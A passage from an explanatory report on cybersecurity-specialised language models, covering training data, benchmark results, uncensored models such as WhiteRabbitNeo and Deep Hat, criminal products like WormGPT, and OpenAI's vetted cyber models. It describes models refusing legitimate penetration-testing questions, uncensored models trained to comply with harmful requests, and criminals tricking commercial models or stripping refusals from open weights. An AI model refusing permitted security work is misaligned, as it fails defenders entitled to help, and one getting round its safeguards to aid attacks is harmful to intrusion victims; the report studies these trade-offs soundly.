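Neither version had dedicated safety training. Cisco tested their refusals with 400 HarmBench prompts that ask for harmful content, from malware to hate speech and self-harm. A model passes a prompt if it refuses or gives a safe answer. Weerawardhena and colleagues report that the Instruct model passed 92 percent of the prompts on its own and 99 percent with LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens requests and answers. Yang and colleagues report a 95 percent pass rate for the Instruct model.

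Many of the Reasoning model's refusals depended on Cisco's system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The model passed 93 percent of the 400 requests with the prompt and 54.25 percent without it, failing 183 requests instead of 28. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct passed 62.75 percent, but Yang and colleagues do not state which system prompt it had, if any. Cisco lists the 93 percent result on the Reasoning model's download page but omits the 54.25 percent result.

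The prompt instructs the model to refuse requests for malware or ransomware, as well as anything unrelated to cybersecurity. The second instruction may have inflated the score, because a model that refuses every off-topic question will pass a test on self-harm or hate speech for that reason alone. Cisco gives no separate result for malware requests. As Weerawardhena and colleagues point out, whoever runs the model can also rewrite or delete the prompt.

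### The case for open release

Kassianik and colleagues argue that the safety guardrails on commercial models hinder defenders. They write that attackers don't have this problem because "serious threat actors have the compute and data resources" to train their own models. They released Foundation-Sec-8B to reduce this disadvantage. Cisco adds that organizations can run the model on their own machines, which suits those that aren't allowed to send their data to an outside service.

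Cisco's tests do not address the complaint about guardrails, because they don't measure how often commercial models or Cisco's own models refuse legitimate security work. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench but be useless to defenders. Defenders could also avoid commercial guardrails by downloading Llama 3.1-8B. Beyond that, Foundation-Sec-8B offers them better threat-intelligence work from a small model. In one practical example, Kassianik and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, it beat Llama 3.1-8B by over 10 percent in an internal test of finding ATT&CK techniques in threat reports.

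The claim about attackers has no source. Even if true, it covers only attackers with money and expertise, and less capable ones can download the model as easily as any defender. Cisco's list of uses for the model includes plans for red teams, who attack a client with permission, and rules out malware and attack plans against specific organizations. But the model can't check who is asking, and nothing in a downloaded copy enforces the list.

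The measured gains would be of little use to an intruder, who can exploit a weakness without knowing its catalogue number. Nothing in the published results suggests that the release made attacks easier, but Cisco did not run tests that could have detected such an effect.

If Cisco is right that serious attackers can train their own models, removing security text from a general-purpose model's training data would not stop them either, because they could collect the same public pages and train on them. Foundation-Sec-8B doesn't show how well that would work on a filtered model, because Llama 3.1-8B already scored 0.630 on root-cause mapping before Cisco added any security text.

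## RedSage and other published recipes for adding security data

Cisco explained how it built Foundation-Sec-8B but did not release the training text. In January 2026, researchers at Khalifa University, the University of Bonn and the University of Milan published RedSage, an 8-billion-parameter model that comes with its data and code as well as its weights. The release leaves out copyrighted material unless the rights holder agrees, but apart from that, anyone can repeat the training or apply it to another base model by changing a configuration file. The researchers also tested versions trained on only part of the data, which shows roughly what each part contributed.

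### Finding security pages in a general web collection

Most of RedSage's training text comes from FineWeb, the cleaned web collection that Cisco had decided against. To find the security pages in it, the researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT-base, a small model that classifies text, on 4.62 million texts from Reddit, the question site Stack Exchange and a repository of research papers. They took the labels from forum categories, tags and keywords, so they did not need a language model to label the examples, as Cisco's researchers did.

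The classifier had 93.8 percent precision and 90.2 percent recall on about 2,460 held-out web articles. It selected about 125 million documents from FineWeb, containing 89.8 billion of the collection's roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.6 percent. This was far more than Cisco used, even if FineWeb's cleaning had discarded some security text.

RedSage trained on only a fraction of this text. The researchers first mixed in the general educational text that guards against forgetting, equal to 30 percent of the security text, then removed near-duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens. They divided these into 20 portions by date and, to limit the cost, stopped after training on the five most recent. These five portions, which they call CyberFineWeb, contain about 13 million documents and 11.7 billion tokens. If removing duplicates affected both kinds of text equally, a little under a quarter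 of CyberFineWeb is general text, which leaves about 9 billion tokens of security text.

### Curated documents and synthetic conversations

Web pages vary in quality, so the researchers also put together RedSage-Seed, a set of 28,637 documents from public sources that they trusted. They later turned each category into conversations for instruction tuning:

| Category | Documents | Tokens (millions) | Conversations |
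|---|---|---|---|
| General security knowledge | 6,924 | 16.4 | 67,635 |
| Frameworks, such as MITRE ATT&CK | 3,715 | 10.5 | 39,908 |
| Offensive skills | 4,032 | 37.8 | 38,870 |
| Command-line tools | 12,943 | 78.9 | 109,261 |
| Tools in Kali Linux, a system for penetration testers | 1,023 | 6.3 | 10,506 |

The offensive-skills category consists of hacking tutorials, write-ups of penetration tests and solutions to hacking contests. It makes up only 14 percent of the documents but a quarter of the tokens, because these documents are long. Most of them are attack instructions in the sense used here, and RedSage, unlike Google or Cisco, reports how many were included. However, more than half of the seed text is ordinary documentation for command-line programs, most of which a filter for dangerous text would not remove.

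A further 459,473 documents, totaling 700 million tokens, went into continued pretraining only. They include programming tutorials, internet standards, security news and records from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known flaws.

Two software agents generated the conversations using Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B, each following its own standing instructions. The Planner reads a piece of a document, lists the skills it could teach, and suggests ways to turn each one into a dialogue. Given the manual for a program that lists the devices on a local network, it proposed lessons on building commands, interpreting the output and fixing configuration problems. The Augmenter then writes the dialogues, for example between a senior engineer and a junior tester. After automatic checks for format, consistency and relevance, 266,180 conversations remained,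 about nine for every seed document.

This method can turn almost any text into instruction data, but it does not give the model practice. The speakers discuss commands without running them, so the process doesn't test whether a command works.

### What each stage of training added

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. They continued its pretraining on CyberFineWeb and then on the curated text. The table shows each version's scores before any instruction tuning. The average covers nine existing security tests. Two of them, root-cause mapping and true-or-false statements about known vulnerabilities, also have their own columns. The last column comes from RedSage's own test and does not count towards the average.

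| Training text added | Average (%) | Root-cause mapping | Statements about vulnerabilities | Offensive-skills questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B-Base) | 80.81 | 63.50 | 75.05 | 88.23 |
| CyberFineWeb | 82.66 | 67.60 | 81.34 | 88.81 |
| Curated text | 84.45 | 78.60 | 85.47 | 88.82 |
| Both | 84.56 | 78.40 | 87.20 | 88.72 |

The curated text alone raised the average by 3.64 points, nearly all of the 3.75-point gain from combining it with CyberFineWeb, even though it contains at most 850 million tokens, less than a tenth as many as CyberFineWeb. The CyberFineWeb stage took about 3,200 of the project's 4,096 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

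About four-fifths of the total gain comes from the two tests shown separately. Both tests cover public vulnerability records, and the curated text includes 194,134 records from the NVD. Memorized answers may therefore explain some of the gain, as with Cisco's model. The contamination check that *RedSage* describes compared the synthetic conversations with the project's own test questions, not the pretraining text with outside tests.

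The offensive-skills column matters most for filtering. A language model wrote those questions from the seed documents, which the later versions of RedSage were trained on. Those versions still improved by only about half a point, because Qwen3-8B-Base could already answer 88 percent of the questions. An ordinary model trained on unfiltered text had evidently learned most of what they cover. However, the questions are multiple-choice, and recognizing the right answer is much easier than carrying out an attack.

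After instruction tuning, RedSage averaged 81.30 percent on the nine tests, 5.59 points more than Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own chat version of the same base model. Preference tuning on general examples then lowered the average slightly, to 81.10. Security data may not explain the whole lead over Qwen3-8B, because after preference tuning RedSage also led by 8.4 points on general tests of subjects such as school mathematics and common sense, where security text is very unlikely to have helped. Much of the difference could come from RedSage's general instruction data. Comparing the base models gives a cleaner measure of the security data's effect. RedSage's base model scored 3.75 points higher on security, but its general average was 1.6 points lower, despite the educational pages.

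The choice of base model mattered more than the added text. Qwen3-8B-Base, with no extra security training, beat Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B by almost 4 points on these tests. RedSage scored one point below Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose chat model four times its size.

The whole process took about 134 hours, mostly on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, which the team used through a European programme that gives researchers supercomputer time. The data also improved a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with much less computing. The team fine-tuned about 1 percent of the model's parameters on the seed documents and half of the conversations, and its score on RedSage's multiple-choice test rose from 85.4 to 87.5 percent.

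### The same classifier can collect or remove

The developer of a general-purpose model could run RedSage's classifier over FineWeb and delete the pages that the RedSage team kept. Progress in either collecting or removing security text therefore helps with the other. A developer could also remove the pages in CyberFineWeb from FineWeb directly. Similarly, developers could use the sources of RedSage's offensive-skills documents as training data or exclude them.

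RedSage's classifier would work less well for removing security text, though, because it misses about one security page in ten. If that rate holds for FineWeb, a developer who deleted everything the classifier caught would leave behind roughly 10 billion tokens of security text, about as much as RedSage took from the web in total. The RedSage team didn't need the missed pages, because it used only a quarter of its cleaned collection and got most of its improvement from the much smaller curated set.

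False alarms also affect data collectors and developers who filter data differently. Security articles were much more common in the classifier's test set than they are on the web, so the share of off-topic pages in CyberFineWeb is probably higher than the 6 percent measured in testing. A collector wastes some training time on these pages, whereas a developer who deletes them loses harmless knowledge. That loss would be limited, since the classifier flagged only about half a percent of FineWeb, and losing the defensive security pages would be a bigger problem.

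Filtering out descriptions of attacks while keeping defensive pages requires a classifier that can tell the two apart, and developers of security models have reasons to build one too. Ovadia and colleagues, who made MiST at the company Dream, collected 7,916 security blog posts and had GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, score each one for its relevance to threat intelligence. They kept 2,995, selecting for concrete accounts of attackers' behaviour over general or purely defensive commentary. A developer trying to remove attack data while preserving defensive advice could use much the same instructions and keep the pages that this method rejects.

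### Primus, XekRung and MiST

RedSage built on earlier public data. Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) released Trend Micro's collection of security datasets in *Primus* because they had found few open ones, and especially little text for pretraining. The collection contains about 2.6 billion tokens for continued pretraining, only 835 examples for instruction tuning, and a set of worked reasoning examples. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes the pretraining text as a mixture of blogs, books, Wikipedia, MITRE material and pages filtered from a general web crawl, with some versions rewritten by a language model. On RedSage's nine tests, a model trained on Primus scored 71.7 percent, against 68.5 for the Llama chat model it started from. Public datasets like Primus save later developers some of the work of collecting data. RedSage's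 curated text includes 80,336 documents from Primus, and the MiST team used Primus in an experiment of its own.

Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (April 2026) describes 5 billion tokens that combine public text with Alibaba's own alerts, system logs, detection rules and internal manuals, which outsiders cannot collect. The code in the dataset includes working exploit demonstrations. A web filter has no effect on a company's private records, and a large company has many of them.

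XekRung was also trained with RL, both on questions with checkable answers and on multi-step security tasks with tools. It is the only one of these models for which RL was a main part of training. Alibaba Security AGI Lab argues that RL and other dedicated training are necessary because a general-purpose model with a search tool can find facts about a vulnerability but cannot reason about it as an expert would. In the headline results, XekRung-8B averaged 81.0 percent on 15 security tests, against 72.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. These results do not settle the question, because the tests cover threat intelligence, vulnerability analysis, general security knowledge and certification, and Qwen3-8B had no search tool.

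MiST, which appeared in September 2026, has by far the smallest collection of human-written text, a seed of 64.7 million tokens. Vulnerability records make up more than a third of it. Ovadia and colleagues had a Qwen model expand the seed into 936 million tokens of synthetic text, about two-thirds of it textbook chapters and blog posts. They then used the same model to grade the samples and dropped any that scored below 8 out of 10. This removes obvious failures, but they acknowledge that a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

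| Model | Base model | Text for continued pretraining | Synthetic data | Main training stages | Average gain over the general chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | About 2.6 billion tokens | Rewritten versions of some documents | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning | 3.2 points |
| RedSage | Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.7 billion web tokens, part of them general, and 850 million curated | All 266,180 security conversations | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning | 5.4 points |
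| XekRung | Qwen3-8B | 5 billion tokens | Part of the data | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning, RL | 9.0 points |
| MiST | Qwen3-8B-Base | 976 million tokens, 4 percent of them general | All the security text, and 307,679 conversations | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning | 13.1 points |

The results in the last column can't be compared directly, because each team chose its own tests. The same Qwen3-8B scored 75.7 percent on RedSage's tests, 72.0 on XekRung's and 48.6 on MiST's, and harder tests leave more room for improvement. The MiST team ran several of the models on one set of 13 tests, where Primus averaged 50.6, Foundation-Sec-8B 53.5, RedSage 56.5 and MiST 61.7. This comparison is fairer, although the MiST team also chose the tests and built the highest-scoring model.

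MiST did more than RedSage to prevent memorized answers. It removed the vulnerability records that appear in the root-cause mapping test before generating any text, and later deleted any training sample that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. MiST still scored about 74 percent on root-cause mapping, compared with 53.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, so memorized records are unlikely to explain all of security models' improvement on this test.

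Training on attack data also did not make MiST more likely to help attackers. On a test of requests for help with techniques from ATT&CK, Qwen3-8B responded safely 75.8 percent of the time and the finished MiST model 85.3 percent. Specialization can weaken safeguards, as it did in the fine-tuned Llama model that lost most of its resistance to prompt injection, but the MiST result shows that this does not always happen. The team calls its safety test preliminary, and the test did not cover persistent users or models with tools.

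### How little data is enough?

MiST argues that rewriting a small, well-chosen collection helps more than gathering more raw text. It compares its model with the same base model trained on 2.4 billion tokens of raw text (its seed text and Primus) and given the same instruction tuning. MiST's model did better on nearly every test with less than half as much text. Similarly, RedSage's curated documents helped more than a web collection over ten times as large.

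With only MiST's instruction tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 57.6. Continued pretraining on the synthetic text before that tuning raised the average to 62.4. Plain paraphrases of the seed, used alone, reached 60.3. The textbook chapters and blog posts came to more than three times as much text but reached only 59.2, so the number of tokens was not the most important factor. The complete mixture did better than any one kind of text.

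Levi and colleagues at IBM left out continued pretraining altogether. They trained their CyberPal 2.0 models, which have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, on synthetic instructions. Experts helped define an answer format for each of 105 kinds of task, and a language model searched for evidence and rewrote the answers to fit the format. The team reports average gains of 7 to 14 percent. Its 20-billion-parameter model beat Google's Sec-Gemini v1 on root-cause mapping but not on threat-intelligence knowledge.

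MiST's base model had already learned a great deal about security before it was trained on the 65-million-token MiST seed. If security made up half a percent of Qwen's 36 trillion training tokens, as it does of FineWeb, the base model was trained on about 180 billion tokens on the subject, nearly 3,000 times the size of the seed. The seed may mainly have helped the model use what it had already learned, so the result doesn't show that 65 million tokens are enough to teach a model security.

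The synthetic text also contains knowledge from the model that wrote it. Seed documents average about 295 tokens, while the textbook chapters and blog posts average 2,416. Some of the extra length is explanation and repetition, but some probably comes from what the writing model learned in its own pretraining. Training on this kind of synthetic data passes knowledge from one model to another, so a developer who wanted to specialize a filtered model could use an unfiltered one to write the missing text from a few short records.

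No one knows how much text that would take for security. Finding out would require applying MiST's recipe to a base model that had never seen security text, much as O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered biology models by training them on the removed subject. MiST does show that specializing an unfiltered model takes little computing. Training the 8-billion-parameter version took about seven hours on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors, not counting the time to write the synthetic text.

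Most of these tests measure knowledge, and MiST did much worse on PrimeVul, which is closer to practical work. PrimeVul pairs vulnerable functions from real C and C++ code with their repaired versions, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Qwen3-8B got about 2 percent of pairs right, and the finished MiST model about 10 percent. Further training on examples of the task raised MiST to 16.3 percent but Qwen3-8B only to 2.8 percent. The security text had made MiST a much better starting point for learning the skill, but it still failed on most pairs.

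## WhiteRabbitNeo, Deep Hat and other uncensored models for penetration testers

The developers of RedSage, MiST and Foundation-Sec-8B mainly wanted to add security knowledge to their models. WhiteRabbitNeo's developer instead started from the problem that many language models refuse to help even with legal attacks. WhiteRabbitNeo and its successor, Deep Hat, are uncensored, meaning their developers trained them to answer requests that other models refuse.

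### Why penetration testers run into refusals

A penetration tester first finds the machines on the client's network and the programs running on them, then looks for a weak point in those programs and exploits it. Once inside, the tester may try to gain an administrator's rights, copy out data and erase the traces, because real intruders do this and the client wants to know whether its staff would notice.

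A language model can suggest what to do at each stage. Nizon-Deladoeuille, Stefánsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Supporting Penetration Testing Education with Large Language Models*, asked six models 15 questions of this kind. In one question, the tester has reached a server through an ordinary account and asks how to become its administrator. An intruder would ask the same thing. Only the client's permission separates the two, and the model cannot check it, so training a model to refuse intruders also makes it refuse some testers.

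Andy Manoske, a vice president at Kindo, which owns WhiteRabbitNeo, told SecurityWeek that censoring the big general-purpose models means "you can't ask security questions about your own infrastructure". He had a product to promote, and the test only partly supports his claim. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 4 of the 15 questions, although about half of the questions mentioned permission or a legal, ethical or educational purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B refused none. Those models date from 2024, and developers have changed their rules since. OpenAI now offers vetted users models that refuse less security work, so it evidently sees some merit in the complaint.

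### From WhiteRabbitNeo to Deep Hat

Migel Tissera introduced the first WhiteRabbitNeo model in December 2023. WhiteRabbitNeo released an early version with 13 billion parameters as a public preview, partly "to assess the societal impact of such an AI", but did not say how it would measure that impact. The licence forbids illegal and military use and makes users solely responsible for what they do with the model. No technical measure enforces these terms or Cisco's list of uses.

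Kindo, which sells software for managing how companies use AI, then bought the project. Williams announced the purchase, together with a message from Tissera, in *Kindo, the pioneering AI Access Security Broker (AIASB), has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo*. Tissera wrote that somebody needed to build an AI for offensive security, and that building it in public would bring transparency and accountability to a "dark art". He added that the project needed outside money to grow. He stayed on as an adviser and kept training the models.

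Later versions moved from one family of open-weight base models to another:

| Version | Date | Base model | Training data, according to its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public models, including one of 13 billion parameters | From December 2023 | Released under the Llama 2 licence | Not stated |
| Version 2, with 8 or 70 billion parameters | By August 2024 | Llama 3.1 | About 100,000 samples |
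| Version 2.5, 7 billion | By October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 Coder | 1.7 million samples |
| Version 3, 7 billion | May 2025 | Qwen 2.5 Coder | More than a million question-and-answer pairs |
| Deep Hat v2, 30 billion | Undated | Not stated | Attack patterns, security tasks and material from the dark web, in unstated amounts |

The dates for versions 2 and 2.5 are when WhiteRabbitNeo last updated the files on the download site Hugging Face. The sample counts come from *Update to Open Source WhiteRabbitNeo Project Brings Smarter AI to DevSecOps*, a news article about version 2.5. It describes the samples as both offensive and defensive but doesn't give their length, so the 17-fold increase can't be compared with the token counts that Cisco and RedSage published. Manoske also claimed in the article that version 2.5 could write novel attacks in more than 180 programming and scripting languages, but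 he gave no test results to support this.

Vann (2025), in *Introducing Whiterabbitneo V3*, gives a little more detail on how version 3 was trained. Kindo drew the question-and-answer pairs from security incidents and from how people used earlier versions. The pairs cover web security, malware and vulnerability databases. Kindo ordered the tasks by difficulty, starting with recall and moving on to problems such as finding the one faulty setting in a long configuration file. This is instruction tuning, and Vann mentions no continued pretraining or hands-on practice. He doesn't explain how the million pairs relate to the previous version's 1.7 million samples.

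By August 2025 WhiteRabbitNeo had a new name, Deep Hat. The first three generations were open-weight, but Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* describes the current version as proprietary and says it runs inside Kindo's own product. The older open project "remains available for reference". Deep Hat v2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of the parameters, which makes a large model faster to run. Kindo claims it beats general-purpose models up to four times its size at hacking contests and offensive security work, but publishes no scores with the claim.

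### Added knowledge or added willingness

If the extra training had taught version 2 much about security, the model should have beaten Llama 3.1 on Cisco's knowledge tests. Kassianik and colleagues ran both sizes of the model and both of the Llama models they came from:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.678 | 0.680 |
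| CTIBench-RCM (root-cause mapping) | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| CyberMetric | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| SecBench | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.832 | 0.836 |

All eight differences are within the ordinary variation between runs. Cisco's own model, made from the same Llama 3.1-8B, gained 9 points on root-cause mapping, so the tests can detect added knowledge. Version 2 may therefore have learned something from its samples, but not the kind of knowledge these tests measure.

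The most likely explanation is that the training mainly changed which requests the model agrees to and how it answers them. Cisco's scores are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because a model has no reason to refuse a multiple-choice question about a security standard. The scores also don't measure practical skill, so version 2 could have become much better at choosing commands and recovering from failed ones without scoring higher on CTIBench.

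*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) directly measured how often models comply with harmful requests, though it covered uncensored models in general, not just those for security work. The researchers trained a program to identify uncensored models from their links to other models and to training datasets, then checked a sample by sending harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones. The uncensored models complied with 69.29 percent of the requests on average, so "uncensored" doesn't mean that a model answers everything. The ordinary models complied with 23.12 percent on average.

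Deep Hat's first version may also have gained some knowledge. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.664 on root-cause mapping, against 0.572 for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's general chat model. The vulnerability databases in Kindo's training material could explain the difference. The two models scored almost the same on the CTIBench multiple-choice questions (0.645 and 0.644), but Deep Hat was 5 points behind on SecBench and scored 0.462 on a test of difficult mathematics, where Qwen scored 0.699.

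But Kindo says it built Deep Hat on Qwen's Coder model, which Alibaba trained for programming, not the chat model in Cisco's comparison. Some of the differences could therefore come from the base model. The root-cause gain is also fragile, since Deep Hat's score fell far in Cisco's next report because of how it formatted its answers. A fair comparison would test Deep Hat against the exact Qwen Coder model it came from, with the same questions and rules for reading the answers.

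Smaller projects make similar models with less data. *NEOS v10* is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned for offensive and defensive work. Its maker trained it on a little over 25,000 examples and designed the model to act, observe the result and change its plan. The maker reports that it scored 85.0 percent on the computer-security part of MMLU, against 84.0 for the base model. That part has only 100 questions, so the improvement is one more correct answer. On the 10,000-question version of CyberMetric, the maker reports 86.4 percent for NEOS and about 78 for the base model. The base figure looks low, because Cisco measured 85.9 percent for a Qwen 2.5 model less than a quarter of the size, although Cisco used CyberMetric's smaller, checked set.

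### Hands-on tests

Kindo has published one practical result, for version 3. Vann reports that the model solved 5 percent of the 40 tasks in Cybench, or two tasks. Each task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player must find and exploit a flaw in a system to reach a secret piece of text, called the flag. *Cybench* (2024) took the tasks from four competitions, and they range from guessing simple passwords to taking full control of a remote server.

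Vann points out that version 3 matched or beat models 10 to 20 times its size, such as Llama 3-70B, while running on a single graphics processor. That matters to testers who need to work on their own machines. But version 3 solved only two tasks, so one lucky attempt would change the score by half. Vann also gives no result for Qwen 2.5 Coder without Kindo's training, so the added data may not have helped with either task.

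The best independent evidence is a test by Nizon-Deladoeuille and colleagues. They attacked a practice server and a website, both deliberately insecure, and asked each model the same 15 questions, such as how to crack a password or get data off the server. A person carried out the advice, and a model succeeded at a task if it gave precise instructions that produced the expected result.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 15 | Questions refused |
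|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1 |
| WhiteRabbitNeo | 11 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 4 |

WhiteRabbitNeo solved three more tasks than Llama 3.1-405B, although neither refused anything. This suggests that WhiteRabbitNeo's training did more than remove refusals, perhaps by teaching it to give commands that work as written. On five tasks it offered a working method that no other model suggested, and only GPT-4o mini did this as often. Yet both OpenAI models did better overall without special security training, so an ordinary commercial model already had most of the knowledge these tasks required.

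The study's limits make a gap of two or three tasks hard to interpret. Each model got one attempt at each question, and the same model can answer well one time and badly the next. The researchers used the version of WhiteRabbitNeo on its public website but did not say which version it was, and they did not test its base model. The tasks are standard classroom exercises. The models only gave advice and did not have to run a command, read the output and decide what to do next.

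### Criminal use

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, calls WhiteRabbitNeo popular among cybercriminals as well and notes that it will write phishing emails and attack tools. But Talos doesn't say how many criminals use the model or link it to any particular attack.

There is more information about models sold to criminals, but much of it comes from people with something to sell. WormGPT, one of the first widely known models of this kind, appeared on hacking forums in July 2023 as a subscription service. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it was reportedly a version of GPT-J 6B, an older open-weight model. Its creator claimed to have trained it on confidential data with an emphasis on malware. The data allegedly included malware code, exploit write-ups and phishing templates, which would make it an early model specialized on attack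 data. Nobody outside the project has confirmed any of this. The creator closed the service within weeks, blaming the publicity.

Other sellers have since copied the name or the idea:

| Product | What the seller claims | What outside researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | Fine-tuned on confidential malware data | It wrote fluent, persuasive phishing messages |
| FraudGPT | Writes "undetectable" malware, finds leaks and builds phishing pages | The seller gave Talos a login that did not work, then asked for more money |
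| WormGPT 4 (2025) | An AI "without boundaries"; the makers won't say whether they trained a model at all | It wrote a working script that encrypts a victim's files, and a ransom note |
| KawaiiGPT (2025) | A custom-built model with more than 500 registered users | It wrote a phishing email and simple scripts for spreading through a network and stealing email |

Unit 42's tests show that two of these products produce usable criminal material, but not that training on attack data is the reason. WormGPT 4 might be an ordinary model with added instructions that get around its refusals, and its makers neither confirm nor deny this. KawaiiGPT's creator denies doing the same, but posted an update for users that mentions work involving Grok and Claude, two families of commercial models. The scripts are also basic. Unit 42 writes that KawaiiGPT's code for moving through a network introduces nothing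 very new, although it saves the attacker from learning to write it.

There is little evidence that these products cause additional harm. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are using them, and points to the Telegram channels for WormGPT 4, which has more than 500 subscribers, and KawaiiGPT, which has 180 members. Some of those people may be researchers, journalists or curious onlookers. Lifetime access to WormGPT 4 costs $220, which would deter few criminals, but Unit 42 describes no break-in that depended on either tool. Unit 42 and Cisco also sell security services, so both benefit when customers take a threat seriously.

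Talos gives reasons to doubt that uncensored models are most criminals' first choice. The larger models, which generally work better, need expensive hardware to run privately, and many of the specialized products are frauds. Many criminals therefore trick legitimate commercial models into helping them. OpenAI found that a hacking group called CyberAv3ngers had used its models, but said the group gained only limited help that tools without AI could already provide. Talos likewise expects language models to make familiar attacks faster and easier without giving criminals completely new weapons.

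### The argument over open release

Kindo argues that refusals leave defenders with blind spots. A team may need a working exploit to find out whether a new flaw endangers its servers, and a model that will write only the patch can't provide one. Like Cisco, Vann argues that some users need a model they can run on their own machines, and one with 7 billion parameters fits on a good laptop. But Kindo gives no figures for its claim that censored models refuse "large portions" of real offensive work, and GPT-4o's record in the 15-task test shows that the problem varies a good deal between models.

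Critics reply that an open release helps whoever downloads it. *Update to Open Source WhiteRabbitNeo Project Brings Smarter AI to DevSecOps* warns security teams to assume that criminals already have the model or soon will, as with any open-source tool for penetration testing. Testers and intruders have used the same free attack tools for many years, and the security field has mostly accepted this because defenders learn from them too. But those tools take skill to use, and Unit 42 fears that a model removes much of that requirement, so that novices can run attacks that once took experience.

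Unit 42 wants developers to build strong safeguards into open models and test them against attack before release. Those safeguards may not last, because, as Talos's account shows, researchers have already published ways to remove refusals from open-weight models. If they don't, withholding WhiteRabbitNeo would only have delayed uncensored security models.

Kindo's move to a proprietary model gives it more control than Tissera had over the early releases, which are still in circulation. Kindo can close an account, and Williams advertises features that let a company see who in its organization created what with AI. But Kindo's reasons for the move appear to be mainly commercial. It offers a free trial of Deep Hat and describes no background check like those for Google's Fairwind Program. The move also weakens the original argument for openness, because outsiders can't examine a proprietary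 model's weights to see what its makers added.

The first task in Deep Hat's mission statement is to keep looking for the best coding models to build on. Kindo therefore gets much of its model's ability from developers such as Meta and Alibaba, and a stronger open-weight release gives the next uncensored model a better start with little extra effort or expense. This dependence also means that filtering the base model could affect the uncensored one. If the 100,000 samples used for WhiteRabbitNeo's second version reduced refusals but added almost no knowledge, they would be unlikely to replace what a filter had removed from the base model. But its makers could choose a different base model, as they did when they moved from Llama to Qwen.

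## OpenAI's restricted cyber models, from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

Like WhiteRabbitNeo's makers, OpenAI trains models to accept security work that general-purpose models refuse. Unlike them, it has never let anyone download these models, and it checks who uses them. It released four in 2026, each made from one of its general-purpose models:

| Model | Release | Made from | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
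| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | GPT-5.4 | A restricted group |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Preview on May 7, full version in June | GPT-5.5 | Selected defenders, then about 30 partner organizations |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved customers of the Daybreak Red tier |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

OpenAI was already planning restricted access in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's models had improved from 27 to 76 percent on capture-the-flag challenges in three months. The company expected later models to reach "High", the second-highest level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous abilities. A model at that level might help with complex break-ins or write exploits for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. In March 2026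 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

Little public evidence exists about GPT-5.4-Cyber, which followed a month later. AI Prompt Packs, a minor website, describes it as an apparent response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later models are much better documented, mostly by OpenAI.

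### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Two kinds of safeguard can stop an ordinary user of GPT-5.6 Sol from getting help with an attack. The first is a set of checks outside the model that screen requests and answers. OpenAI may, for example, block an answer or send the request to a less capable model. The second is the model's training, which taught it to refuse some requests even when the checks allow them.

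OpenAI's Daybreak programme handles these safeguards separately in two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the same general-purpose model as everyone else, but without the outer checks. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and confirming that a patch works. Daybreak Red provides the specially trained cyber models for penetration testing, exploit development and advanced vulnerability research. The tiers resemble an arrangement from May. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* lists three options from that time: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

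Individuals and organizations can both apply for access. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and has them attest that their work is authorized. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved networks.

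### What the cyber training does to refusals

OpenAI measured willingness with an internal test of advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. It counted how often each model completed the request:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
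| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

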